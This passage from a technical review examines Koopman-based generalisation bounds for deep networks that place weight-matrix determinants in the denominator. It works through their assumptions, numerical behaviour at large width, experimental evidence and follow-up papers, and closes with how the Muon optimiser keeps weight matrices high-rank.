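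R ≤ (B‖g‖/√n) · ( max(1, Cˢ)/√D )ᴸ · ∏‖K(φⱼ)‖,

where the last product runs over the L − 1 activation functions.

The second theorem also allows layers to widen, as long as each matrix is injective, meaning it maps different inputs to different outputs. For a non-square matrix, det(WᵀW)¹ᐟ⁴ replaces √|det W|. The smoothness s now varies with the width of the layer, and the exponent of Sⱼ is the value of s for the layer's input.

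This version adds a factor Gⱼ for each layer. A widening matrix reaches only part of the space it maps into, and Gⱼ compares the norm of the rest of the network on this part with its norm on the whole space. Gⱼ equals 1 for a square orthogonal matrix. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be small in general, and show that it shrinks as the layer's output gets wider if the rest of the network is a Gaussian function.

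### Repairs for matrices that lose directions

Both theorems give an infinite bound if a singular value is zero. When W discards a direction, h(Wx) is constant along that direction, so the function's norm is infinite. Nearly every classifier has this problem. For example, a last layer that maps 2,048 hidden units to ten classes discards at least 2,038 directions.

One repair keeps the discarded part of the input in extra coordinates. The final function becomes g(y)·ψ(z), where z contains the extra coordinates and ψ equals 1 on a large region and falls to zero outside it. If the data stay inside this region, the modified network makes the same predictions as the original. Hashimoto and colleagues then replace det(WᵀW) with det(I + WᵀW), which is never below 1. (This formula matches a version that copies the whole input. If only the discarded part is copied, the determinant is the product of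 the squares of the non-zero singular values.)

The norm of ψ, however, grows with the volume of the region. With 2,038 extra coordinates, doubling the region's radius multiplies its volume by about 10⁶¹³. So although the repair makes the infinite bound finite, the bound may still be far too large to use.

The other repair inserts a function ψⱼ at each layer and uses weighted Koopman operators, which turn h into ψⱼ(x)·h(Wx). Because ψⱼ decays along the directions that W discards, the result has a finite norm, and the bound uses only the product of the non-zero singular values. The norm of ψⱼ appears as an extra factor, although Gⱼ can cancel it in special cases, such as when both functions are Gaussian.

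With this second repair, a matrix of rank 10 whose non-zero singular values all equal 1 has the same weight factor as an orthogonal matrix, apart from the effect of ψⱼ. But the factor is much more sensitive to scale when the rank is low. At width 1,000, if the ten non-zero singular values all equal 2, the numerator is about 2⁵⁰⁰ and the denominator is only 2⁵. For a full-rank matrix whose singular values all equal 2, the numerator and denominator nearly cancel.

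### Evenness matters, not rank

Hashimoto and colleagues rewrite the weight factor in terms of the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. For a square matrix with spectral norm of at least 1, it is

σ₁^α · ∏ √(σ₁/σᵢ), with α = s − d/2.

They compare this with the corresponding factor in Golowich and colleagues' norm-based bound, which is the Frobenius norm:

σ₁ · √( Σ (σᵢ/σ₁)² ).

Raising a smaller singular value lowers the first expression and raises the second. The table gives both for matrices of width 3, with α = 0.05.

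| Singular values | Koopman factor | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.04 | 3.46 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.07 | 2.45 |
| 2, 1, 0.1 | 6.55 | 2.24 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.87 |
| 1, 1, 0 | infinite | 1.41 |

The Koopman factor is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if all the singular values equal 1, which means the matrix is orthogonal. This holds at any width. For ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, the product of the Koopman factors is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁵. Other researchers had already proposed training networks with orthogonal weights, and Hashimoto and colleagues offer the bound as a justification for those methods.

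Bartlett and colleagues' bound can also be small for full-rank layers, but only if the weights are close to reference matrices chosen before training. The Koopman factor is 1 for every orthogonal matrix, so it doesn't require a reference matrix.

The introduction to the 2024 paper makes a stronger claim, that "if the singular values of Wj are large, the bound gets small", but this is true of the denominator alone. If we multiply a matrix with spectral norm of at least 1 by t > 1, the numerator grows by tˢ and the denominator by t^(d/2). The factor therefore grows by t^α, where α = s − d/2 is positive because s must exceed d/2. Larger weights lower the factor only while the spectral norm is below 1. Hashimoto and colleagues write more accurately in their slides that the bound can be small even if the singular values are large. For example, ten layers of width 1,000 whose singular values all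 equal 10 have a combined weight factor of 10 if α is 0.1, compared with 10²⁵ for the product of the Frobenius norms.

The drawback of a very small α is that the constant B, which limits a function's values in terms of its norm, goes to infinity as s approaches d/2.

High rank doesn't make the factor small either. A square layer of width 1,000 with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/1,000 has rank 1,000, effective rank about 800 and stable rank about 250, so it is high-rank by all three measures. Its largest singular value is close to 2, which makes the numerator about 10¹⁵⁰ when s is near 500. The determinant is about 10⁻²¹⁸, and dividing by its square root multiplies the numerator by 10¹⁰⁹. The factor for this single layer is therefore about 10²⁵⁹, whereas the Frobenius norm of the same matrix is 31.6.

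In a wide layer, even slightly uneven singular values make the factor very large. If half of 1,000 singular values equal 1 and the other half 0.9, the condition number is only 1.11, but the factor is about 3 × 10¹¹. The factor stays below 2 only if the geometric mean of the singular values is within about 0.14% of the largest. The random bulk that Thamm and colleagues found in trained networks is far less even than this. So the bound is small for a narrow class of nearly orthogonal matrices, which excludes most high-rank matrices.

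### From filtering noise to transforming signals

In the 2023 version, Hashimoto and colleagues explained the determinant as a noise filter. In their account, large singular values amplify noise as it passes through the layers and push it into the region where g is almost zero. If g(y) = e^(−y²), for instance, amplifying a disturbance from 1 to 5 reduces g from 0.37 to about 10⁻¹¹. Small singular values would leave the noise where g changes quickly, making the network sensitive to it.

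This explanation relies on amplification, but amplification beyond a spectral norm of 1 does not improve the bound. The explanation also requires a final function that decays to zero, and the usual classifier outputs do not. Hashimoto and colleagues handle sigmoid and softmax outputs by substituting functions that match them on a large region and then fall to zero, but these functions do not cut off noise inside that region. In the 2024 version, they suggest instead that well-conditioned matrices turn signals in directions from which later layers can extract features more easily.

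### The cost of the activation functions

The abstract of the 2024 paper describes the bound for orthogonal weights as "completely independent of the width of the network". This is true of the weight factor, but the full bound also includes the norm of K(φ) for every activation function, and this norm can grow exponentially with width.

Hashimoto and colleagues' experiments use a smooth version of the leaky ReLU, φ, whose slope approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0.5 for large negative ones. If h is a broad, smooth hump centred far out in the region where all coordinates are negative, φ roughly halves every coordinate there. This makes h(φ(x)) about twice as wide as h in each of the d directions, so its volume is about 2ᵈ times larger. For a sufficiently broad hump, the derivatives contribute almost nothing to the norm of h, so K(φ) enlarges the norm by a factor of at least about 2^(d/2).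 At width 1,000, that is 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ per layer, even if all the weight matrices are orthogonal.

The factor Gⱼ might offset some of this growth in layers that widen, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest. But in a network of constant width with orthogonal weights, Gⱼ equals 1, so it doesn't offset any of the growth.

The proof also restricts the activation function. The function must be invertible, and neither it nor its inverse can be too steep. It must also have s bounded derivatives, which means more than 500 at width 1,000. ReLU is not invertible because it maps all negative numbers to zero. The sigmoid and tanh flatten out, so their inverses become infinitely steep, though Hashimoto and colleagues can include them by using weighted operators.

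### Different bounds for early and late layers

Since the Koopman factor is small for even singular values and the older factors are small for low rank, Hashimoto and colleagues propose to use each where it fits. For a network with L layers, they apply the Koopman-based bound to the first l and remove the later ones by peeling, as in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof. Up to a constant, the result is

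2^(L−l) · (product of Frobenius norms, layers l + 1 to L) · (product of Koopman factors, layers 1 to l) / √n.

They choose this order because many networks widen near the input and narrow near the output, so the early matrices can be injective but the late ones cannot.

The combined bound can be much smaller than either bound alone. Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000, with five orthogonal layers followed by five of rank one whose non-zero singular value is 1. The unrepaired Koopman-based bound is infinite because of the rank-one layers. The product of all the Frobenius norms is about 3 × 10⁷ because of the orthogonal layers. In the combined bound, both products equal 1, and only the factor of 2⁵ = 32 remains.

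But combining the two methods restricts the activation function and loosens the bound. The Koopman part needs a final function that decays, so the activation function of layer l must decay, which rules out the ReLU and its usual variants. Peeling also requires a bound on all the outputs of layer l together, while the Koopman-based bound covers one output at a time. Hashimoto and colleagues' worked example adds up the bounds for the individual outputs, so the total grows in proportion to the layer's width. With 1,000 outputs, the 32 becomes 32,000. With 50,000 examples, this bound is vacuous even before we count the activation functions.

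A more general theorem in the paper does not specify the method for the later layers. It multiplies the Koopman factors of the first l layers by the complexity of the remaining layers plus a correction term. The correction term depends on how closely the remaining layers can approximate certain random functions built from the training inputs, and is hard to calculate for a real network.

### Experiments on small networks

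Hashimoto and colleagues first tested whether the bound follows the generalisation gap on a regression problem with three inputs. The target was e^(−|2x−1|²), and they trained on 1,000 random points. The network had a 3 by 3 matrix followed by a 6 by 3 matrix. In five independent runs, the bound fell in proportion to the gap during training.

This is weak evidence for two reasons. The network has only 36 parameters, including biases, for 1,000 training examples, so it is not over-parameterised. The training loss also included a penalty on the spectral norms and on the inverse of the determinants. Training therefore directly lowered quantities that the bound depends on, and the bound and the gap could have fallen together without either affecting the other.

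The second experiment is closer to the original puzzle. Hashimoto and colleagues trained a network with four fully connected layers and about 7.1 million weights on 1,000 MNIST digits. For the first two layers, they added the penalty

0.01 · S + 0.01 / det(I + WᵀW).

In a three-run comparison, test accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it. Without the penalty, accuracy and the condition numbers of the first, second and fourth layers levelled off. With the penalty, the condition number fell in the first two layers and rose in the fourth. The third layer showed no clear pattern.

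Hashimoto and colleagues also measured the angle between the second layer's output and the strong directions of the third weight matrix. With the penalty, the output aligned more closely with those directions as accuracy rose. The researchers take this as evidence that the early layers rotate signals towards directions that later layers can use.

The determinant probably did not contribute to the improvement. The first two layers start as orthogonal matrices, so all 784 singular values of the first layer equal 1, and det(I + WᵀW) is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The second term of the penalty is then about 10⁻²³⁸. Even if every singular value fell to 0.1, the term would be only 0.000004. In practice, the penalty therefore acted only on the spectral norm. This can make the singular values more even by pushing down the largest, but norm-based theories also give a reason to use it, so the experiment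 cannot distinguish the two explanations.

A similar problem affects a test on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a convolutional network. Here the determinant was too large to compute, so Hashimoto and colleagues replaced it and used the penalty

0.1 · S + 0.001 / ‖0.01·I + WᵀW‖

on the first two layers. If the double bars denote the spectral norm, as they do for matrices elsewhere in the paper, the second term equals 0.001/(0.01 + S²). The whole penalty then depends only on the largest singular value and is lowest when that value is about 0.25. But a square matrix of width d with this spectral norm has a Koopman factor of at least 2ᵈ, so the penalty can push the weights towards a larger bound.

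Test accuracy was similar with and without this penalty, but test loss rose less with it, which suggests that the network made fewer confident mistakes. Smaller weights could produce this effect regardless of their spectrum, because they reduce the size of the network's outputs.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tracked the condition numbers of AlexNet's layers while it trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced the ReLU with the smooth leaky ReLU and left out the first layer, whose matrix was too large. As test accuracy rose, the condition number tended to fall in layer 2 and rise in layers 3 and 4. They conclude that their bound describes layer 2 and the older bounds describe layers 3 and 4.

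The different trends are useful because they show that training doesn't move every layer's condition number in the same direction. But they don't test the bound, since no result could have counted against the combination: a falling condition number counts as support for the Koopman-based bound, and a rising one as support for the older bounds. The experiment also didn't vary any layer's condition number to see how the gap responds.

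### Multiplying the layers separately

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they bound each operator separately and multiply the results, whereas a finer analysis would treat neighbouring layers together. Suppose that one linear layer of width 1,000 doubles half of the coordinates and halves the rest, and the next does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the pair should have a factor of 1. But when the layers are bounded separately, each has a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁰, and the product is about 10³⁰¹. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that function spaces defined only on the region that each layer's outputs occupy might help.

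They also note that non-smooth activation functions are excluded, that the size of the activation factor is unknown, and that the network must be modified when a matrix is not injective. In their later paper, Hashimoto and colleagues add that the theory requires an unbounded data space and that Gⱼ is hard to evaluate in many cases. They change the function space to deal with these problems.

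## 2025 to 2026: the bound extended, and whether it explains generalisation

The 2024 version of the Koopman-based bound requires smooth, unbounded activation functions and an unbounded data space. In September 2025, Hashimoto and colleagues posted a version that relaxes these requirements, and they published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The determinants of the weight matrices are still in the denominator, but the theory uses a different measure of a function's size.

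### A norm that ignores slopes

The 2024 bound used a Sobolev norm, which counts both a function's values and its derivatives. The new bound counts only the values:

‖h‖² = ∫ |h(x)|² dx.

Functions for which this integral is finite are called square-integrable, and they form the space L². Functions with kinks and jumps can belong to it, so the activation functions no longer have to be smooth.

The effect of a weight matrix also becomes simpler. Substituting y = Wx gives

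∫ |h(Wx)|² dx = (1/|det W|) · ∫ |h(y)|² dy,

so the Koopman operator of W multiplies the norm of every function by exactly 1/√|det W|. The Sobolev version also had a power of the spectral norm in the numerator, because W can make a function steeper. The L² norm takes no account of steepness, so the numerator disappears. The table compares the two factors for matrices of width 3, with the same smoothness setting as in the earlier examples.

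| Singular values | Condition number | 2024 factor | 2026 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,259 | 1.00 |

Larger weights now always lower the factor. It no longer matters how evenly sized the singular values are, because a matrix with singular values 100, 1 and 0.01 has the same determinant as the identity. The factor is still finite only for full-rank matrices, because a matrix without full rank has a determinant of zero, but it is now small for any matrix that expands volume, even a poorly conditioned one. For the random Gaussian layer of width 1,000 discussed earlier, the new factor is about 10¹⁰⁹ instead of 10²⁵⁹.

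### Smoothing the network

The L² norm has a drawback that the Sobolev norm was chosen to avoid. A function can have a tiny L² norm and still take a huge value at a single point, so a limit on the norm doesn't limit the network's output on a training example. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore replace the network f with a smoothed version, which averages f over a small neighbourhood of each input:

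F(x) = ∫ f(y) · p(y) dy, with p(y) = (c/π)^(d/2) · e^(−c|y−x|²).

Here d is the number of inputs, and p is a Gaussian hump centred on x. A larger c makes the hump narrower, and F approaches f as c goes to infinity.

To bound the complexity of these smoothed networks, they define a kernel, which is a measure of similarity, on the parameters. It compares two settings of the weights by taking the inner product of the two functions the network computes with them. For a fixed input x, the smoothed output is a function of the weights and belongs to the function space that the kernel generates. In that space, unlike in L², a function's value at a given weight setting is an inner product.

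The rest of the proof is short. For random signs sᵢ and n training inputs, the sum Σ sᵢF(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with the signed sum of the n humps. It is therefore at most ‖f‖ times the length of that signed sum. Random signs cancel the cross terms on average, so the length is at most about √n · ‖p‖, and

R ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖p‖ / √n.

The same argument works directly in L², without the kernel, and a later paper by Hashimoto and Iwata proves its results that way.

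### From invertible to arbitrary weights

For invertible matrices, the starting point is that √|det W| · h(Wx) has the same L² norm as h(x). If every layer includes this scaling, the norm of the network doesn't depend on the weights at all. Removing the scaling again puts the determinants in the denominator. With g for the final function and φⱼ for the activation functions, the bound is

R ≤ (‖p‖ · ‖g‖ / √n) · ∏ ‖K(φⱼ)‖ · ∏ 1/√|det Wⱼ|.

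For injective matrices, which may widen the network, det(WⱼᵀWⱼ)¹ᐟ⁴ replaces √|det Wⱼ| and a factor Gⱼ appears, as in the 2024 bound. Gⱼ is the norm of the rest of the network on the thin set that layer j reaches, divided by its norm on a full-dimensional region around that set. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that Gⱼ is at most 1 if this region is large enough and the rest of the network stays away from zero on it. However, enlarging the region lowers Gⱼ only by making the later factors larger, because Gⱼ times the norm on the region always equals the norm on the thin set.

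The theorem for general matrices uses the product of the non-zero singular values, multiplied by the volume of the region that the layer's inputs occupy in the directions W discards (the proof needs only the square root of this volume). The paper infers that a network generalises well if each layer discards directions in which its input contains only a little noise, and notes that this doesn't contradict the noise-filtering argument of Arora and colleagues. But this volume is as sensitive to scale as the one in the 2024 repair. For a last layer that discards 2,038 directions, the square root of the volume is about 10³⁰⁷ if the inputs span an interval of length 2 in each direction, and about 10⁻³⁰⁷ if the length is ½.

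A further result covers convolutional layers with average pooling. The determinant becomes the product of the filter's Fourier components, which measure how strongly the filter passes each frequency. The theorem requires all of these components to be non-zero. This excludes, for example, an edge detector whose entries sum to zero, because its zero-frequency component is zero.

### Which activation functions the theorems cover

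Hashimoto and colleagues can now include tanh, the sigmoid and the Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope a. They also calculate the norm of each activation function's Koopman operator, which the 2024 paper left open. It depends on how much the function compresses volume:

- For the Leaky ReLU with a below 1, it is a^(−d/2) at width d. With a = 0.1 and a width of 1,000, this is 10⁵⁰⁰.
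- For tanh with inputs between −b and b, it is cosh(b)ᵈ. With b = 1 and a width of 1,000, this is about 10¹⁸⁸.
- For the sigmoid, it is at least 2ᵈ, which is about 10³⁰¹ at a width of 1,000.

These numbers apply to each layer, so the factors are easier to evaluate than before but still grow exponentially with width.

The theorems don't cover the exact ReLU, because h(φ(x)) then equals h(0) on a whole half-line. A function in L² can be arbitrarily large at one point without having a large norm, so no finite multiple of the norm of h bounds the norm of h(φ(x)). The paper suggests that weighted Koopman operators might help, and leaves this for future work.

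### Experiments with the new penalties

All three experiments use 1,000 training examples and three independent runs per setting.

The first repeats the three-input regression problem from 2024, now with tanh as the activation function. As training progressed, the generalisation error fell roughly in proportion to a quantity r, which combines the activation factor, the size of the output and the determinants. But Hashimoto and colleagues had added 0.1r to the training loss, so training lowered r directly, as in the 2024 experiment. This makes the correlation weak evidence. The network is still far too small to be over-parameterised. A more informative test would leave r out of the loss and compare many trained networks that fit the data equally well.

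The second experiment returns to the fully connected MNIST network of the 2024 paper. The penalty is 0.01 times the sum of three terms, calculated from the first two layers. One grows as the activation function compresses its inputs more, one is the sum of the spectral norms, and one is

1/(1 + det(W₁ᵀW₁)¹ᐟ⁴) + 1/(1 + det(W₂ᵀW₂)¹ᐟ⁴).

Networks trained with this penalty reached higher test accuracy than networks trained with the 2024 penalty.

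This comparison is more relevant to high rank than the previous one, where the determinant term was too small to have any effect. The first two layers start as orthogonal matrices, so each fraction starts at ½. Lowering all 784 singular values of the first layer by 1% raises its fraction to 0.98, and raising them by 1% lowers it to 0.02. The term therefore has an effect, but only for matrices whose determinant is close to 1. Together with the penalty on the spectral norm, it pushes the singular values closer to each other. It could explain the improvement, but so could the activation term, which is also new. Testing each term separately would help to distinguish their effects.

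The third experiment used the convolutional network LeNet on the same digits, with tanh activations. The penalty again had three parts, which kept the tanh units away from their flat regions, raised each layer's smallest singular value and limited the norm of the last layer. The penalty raised test accuracy. Part of the improvement has ordinary explanations, because units in the flat regions of tanh pass back almost no gradient and a smaller last layer makes a classifier less overconfident. The combined penalty therefore helped on a small training set, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the singular values from the effects of the other two parts.

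### Small norms from narrow spikes

A simple example shows what a small L² norm can mean. Take a network with one input, one weight w and the final function e^(−y²), so that f(x) = e^(−(wx)²). Its squared norm is

∫ e^(−2w²x²) dx = √(π/2) / w,

which gives ‖f‖ ≈ 1.12/√w.

| w | L² norm | Steepest slope | Share of the interval from −1 to 1 where f exceeds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 100% |
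| 10 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 86 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 858 | 0.2% |

The norm falls as w grows because the function becomes a narrow spike that is close to zero almost everywhere. A class of such functions has a small generalisation gap, since a network that outputs zero for nearly every input makes about the same error on new data as on the training data, but that error can be large. The Sobolev norm of the same function starts to rise once w exceeds 1, because it also includes the slope.

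A function made of spikes can also memorise its training data. With one spike of height +1 or −1 on each of 1,000 training inputs and w = 100,000,000, it can fit any +1 or −1 labels, yet its L² norm is about 0.0035, far below that of the smooth hump at w = 1. A small L² norm is therefore not evidence that a function has learned a pattern. The theorem remains correct because smoothing removes spikes this narrow, but the smoothed function no longer fits the training data.

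In most networks, other factors offset the determinant. Hashimoto and colleagues remark that which factor rises depends on the activation function. If it flattens out, as tanh and the sigmoid do, larger weights push its inputs into the flat regions, which raises the activation factor. If it is unbounded, as the Leaky ReLU is, larger weights spread the outputs over a larger region, which raises ‖g‖.

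For tanh, we can calculate the balance. Suppose a layer multiplies inputs between −1 and 1 by t. The weights contribute 1/√t per coordinate and tanh contributes cosh(t).

| t | Weights, 1/√t | Tanh, cosh(t) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.59 |
| 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.76 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 27.3 | 13.7 |

Beyond t = 0.77, larger weights make the bound worse. Even at the best value of t, a layer of width 1,000 contributes 1.49¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁴.

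For an output function that doesn't decay, the offset can be exact. Suppose g has size about 1 everywhere and follows a single invertible layer W. The layer maps a data region of volume V to one of volume |det W| · V, so ‖g‖ is √(|det W| · V). Dividing by √|det W| leaves √V, which doesn't depend on the determinant. More generally, the squared L² norm of any network on a bounded region is the region's volume times the average squared output. A classifier that has learned true labels and one that has memorised random labels have outputs of similar size, so this norm is about the same for both.

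### The cost of smoothing

The bound also contains ‖p‖, the norm of the Gaussian used for smoothing. Integrating its square gives

‖p‖² = (c/π)ᵈ · ∫ e^(−2c|y−x|²) dy = (c/π)ᵈ · (π/2c)^(d/2) = (c/2π)^(d/2).

The paper prints (2c/π)^(d/2), which is 2ᵈ times the correct value. It also uses this squared norm in the theorem, although the proof needs only its square root. When c is large, both errors only loosen the bound, so neither makes the theorem false.

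MNIST images have 784 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Smoothing with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel corresponds to c = 50. Then c/2π is 7.96, and

‖p‖ = 7.96^(784/4) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷⁶.

Under the printed formula, which Hashimoto and colleagues also give in their slides, the constant would be about 10⁵⁸⁹. They acknowledge that it grows as the smoothed network approaches the original.

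The squared norm ‖p‖² is about 10³⁵³, the number of boxes with sides of 0.35 that fit into the space of possible images. If the network's outputs have a size of about 1 across that space, the bound is the square root of the ratio of boxes to training examples, so it falls below 1 only if there are more examples than boxes.

A small ‖f‖ can compensate only to a limited extent, even if the trained network is close to zero on most of the images that no camera or pen would produce. Two images that differ in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are a distance of 1 apart. The overlap between their Gaussians, relative to ‖p‖², is e^(−c/2), or about 10⁻¹¹, so the smoothing treats them as almost unrelated. Suppose the smoothed network correctly outputs +1 or −1 for n training images that are all at least this far apart. Each image then adds about 1/‖p‖² to the smallest possible value of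 ‖f‖². So ‖f‖ is at least about √n/‖p‖, and the bound, ‖f‖ · ‖p‖/√n, is at least about 1.

The bound is therefore vacuous for every network of this kind, whatever the rank of its weights. Wider smoothing doesn't easily solve the problem. Setting c to 2π makes ‖p‖ equal to 1, but two images that differ in 100 such pixels still have almost no overlap. Their relative overlap reaches 1/e only when the standard deviation is 5, five times the range from black to white. A network averaged over that much noise would have little in common with the network whose generalisation we want to explain.

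The objection is much weaker when there are few inputs. With three inputs and c = 50, as in a smoothed version of the regression experiment, ‖p‖ is only 4.7, and 1,000 training points are close enough together for their Gaussians to overlap.

### Networks with several outputs

*On the Koopman-Based Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Deep Learning* (Nicosia and Pardalos, 2025) extends the approach to multi-task networks, which predict several related quantities at once. It adds a matrix for each task that describes the task's outputs. The bound includes the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the determinants of the weights remain in the denominator. The paper reports no experiments.

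They also propose a bound for networks with a single output, which they call tighter than the 2024 one. It uses a different function space, and its weight factor is the product of the spectral norms, with no determinant, so high rank brings no advantage. *Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (2025) treats multi-task learning with two kinds of operator and connects one of its bounds to benign overfitting. It leaves experiments on multi-task regression and links to training dynamics for later work.

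*Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning* (Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta, August 2026) gives more careful versions of both kinds of result. Its Sobolev theorems keep the determinants and cover invertible and injective matrices. A separate theorem uses the Brownian norm, ∫ f′(x)² dx, which depends only on the slope of f. This theorem applies to one-dimensional layers without biases and with weights of absolute value at most 1.

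The table gives the factor for a layer with a single weight w in each of these theories.

| Bound | Factor | w = ¼ | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L² norm (2026) | 1/√w | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sobolev norm, one derivative (2024) | max(1, w)/√w | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Brownian norm (Mohammadigohari and colleagues) | √w | 0.5 | 1 | outside the theorem |
| Single-output bound (Nicosia and Pardalos) | w | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

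Whether a large weight makes a network simple or complex depends on the norm. A large weight makes the function narrower, which lowers a norm that measures values, but it raises a norm that measures slopes. The table shows that Nicosia and Pardalos's bound isn't always tighter than the 2024 one, because its factor is twice as large at w = 4. Mohammadigohari and colleagues state that their own bounds apply to different classes of functions and that neither is better in general.

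Mohammadigohari and colleagues also caution that replacing det(WᵀW) with det(I + WᵀW), as in the 2024 experiments, doesn't by itself prove anything about low-rank matrices, which lose directions. They use the replacement only for a rough indicator. In a regression experiment with five random starts, the Brownian indicator was smaller and varied less than the Sobolev one. The two formulas differ only in the power of the spectral norm, and the Sobolev power is larger, so the Brownian indicator must be smaller whenever the spectral norms exceed 1.

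### Networks that solve differential equations

Hashimoto and Iwata (2026), in *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks*, apply the L² bound to networks trained to satisfy differential equations, such as those of fluid flow. The loss depends on the network's derivatives, which the L² norm doesn't control. They therefore smooth the equation's error with a function p that vanishes at the boundary, and integrate by parts. For a linear equation, this moves the derivatives from the network to p, so the earlier bound on the network's norm applies. For a non-linear equation, they use a Taylor expansion, and the bound contains powers of that norm up to the order of the expansion.

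These problems have only two or three inputs, so smoothing itself takes little computation, but the bound again goes to infinity as the smoothing disappears. A network can have a small generalisation gap even when an upper bound on that gap is infinite. It therefore doesn't follow that smoothed networks generalise better than standard ones, though Hashimoto and Iwata take the bound's growth as a sign that they do.

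They tested a penalty based on the bound by training networks on a fluid-flow problem in a unit square, with 100 training points, three runs and hidden layers of width 64. The penalty lowered the test loss for both types of network. For the smoothed type, they set c to 0.1, which gives the smoothing function a radius of 10. The theorem requires this function to vanish at the boundary, but it varies by only about 2% over the unit square, so the loss measures little more than the average error over the whole square.

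In a second problem, which involves a logarithm, they correlated the test error with the penalised quantity raised to the powers 1, 2 and 3, and got 0.879, 0.884 and 0.888. They attribute the increase to non-linearity, but it is very small for an average of three runs. As in the regression experiment of the ICLR paper, the penalised quantity was also part of the training loss.

### Whether training finds such weights

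Even a small, valid bound would not by itself explain why ordinary networks generalise. One would also have to show that ordinary training produces large determinants, because the theorems apply to every network whose determinants exceed some limit, however someone found the weights. Hashimoto and Iwata acknowledge that their bound doesn't take the learning algorithm into account and leave that for future work. Random Gaussian layers start with extremely small determinants, and Thamm and colleagues found that most of the layers' random structure survives training. In the two experiments with fully connected networks, orthogonal starting weights and a penalty on small determinants produce large determinants, which ordinary training may not do.

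The ICLR paper makes a stronger claim in its abstract than in its conclusion. The abstract says that the bound describes why high-rank models generalise well, while the conclusion says only that such networks "can generalize well" and calls the framework a first step towards practical situations. The more modest claim fits the 2024 paper, which presented the bound as a complement to the older ones. Nicosia and Pardalos repeat the argument for combining the two kinds of bound.

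This is reasonable as a statement about upper bounds. Pinto and colleagues conclude from their own bound that deep networks with low-rank layers can generalise better than those with full-rank layers. The two results don't contradict each other, because each gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The L² version could add a useful guarantee for problems with few inputs, narrow layers and an output that decays. For image classifiers, the smoothing constant and the activation factors leave no useful bound to combine with the older ones, which are usually vacuous themselves.

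## 2024 to 2026: training methods that keep weights high-rank

The Koopman-based bound is smallest for weights that ordinary training may not produce. In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, an optimiser that pushes weights closer to that kind. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use it to train large commercial-scale language models. Several studies find that Muon leaves weight matrices with a higher effective rank than Adam, the usual optimiser for such models. Comparing models trained with each optimiser shows whether higher rank goes with better performance in practice, although changing the optimiser affects much besides rank.

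### How Muon changes an update

For each weight matrix in the hidden layers, Muon repeats four steps:

1. It adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier gradients, which gives a matrix B.
2. It decomposes this matrix as B = UΣVᵀ.
3. It replaces every non-zero singular value in Σ with 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. It subtracts a small multiple of UVᵀ from the weights.

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with matrix multiplications. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (Goyal and Ramkumar, 2026) describes a version that divides B by its Frobenius norm and then repeatedly replaces each singular value σ with 3σ − 3.2σ³ + 1.2σ⁵, without changing the directions. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.30, 0.81, 1.15 and then 0.995. A faster, commonly used version leaves the singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5, so its update is only roughly even.

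Adam instead treats each weight separately. It divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient.

If the gradient for a 2 by 2 weight matrix has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), it multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 10 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.1.

| First update | Rows | Singular values | Effective rank |
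|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (5.05, 4.95), (4.95, 5.05) | 10, 0.1 | 1.06 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 |

In this example, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second. Adam moves them only along the first, and Muon moves them equally far along both. But if the gradient were diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1, Adam's first update would be the identity matrix, the same as Muon's. Unlike Muon's update, Adam's depends on how the gradient's directions line up with the individual weights.

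### Why even updates tend to keep rank high

If an update has the same singular directions as the weight matrix, Muon changes every singular value by the same amount. Adding 0.5 to the singular values 3, 1 and 1 raises the effective rank from 2.59 to 2.75. In matrix factorisation, by contrast, gradient descent makes large singular values grow faster than small ones.

Goyal and Ramkumar measured this effect in a language model. They split each update into a part that only rotates the weight matrix's singular directions and a part that changes its singular values. The changes to singular values were concentrated in the strongest directions of the weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, but were spread almost evenly with Muon.

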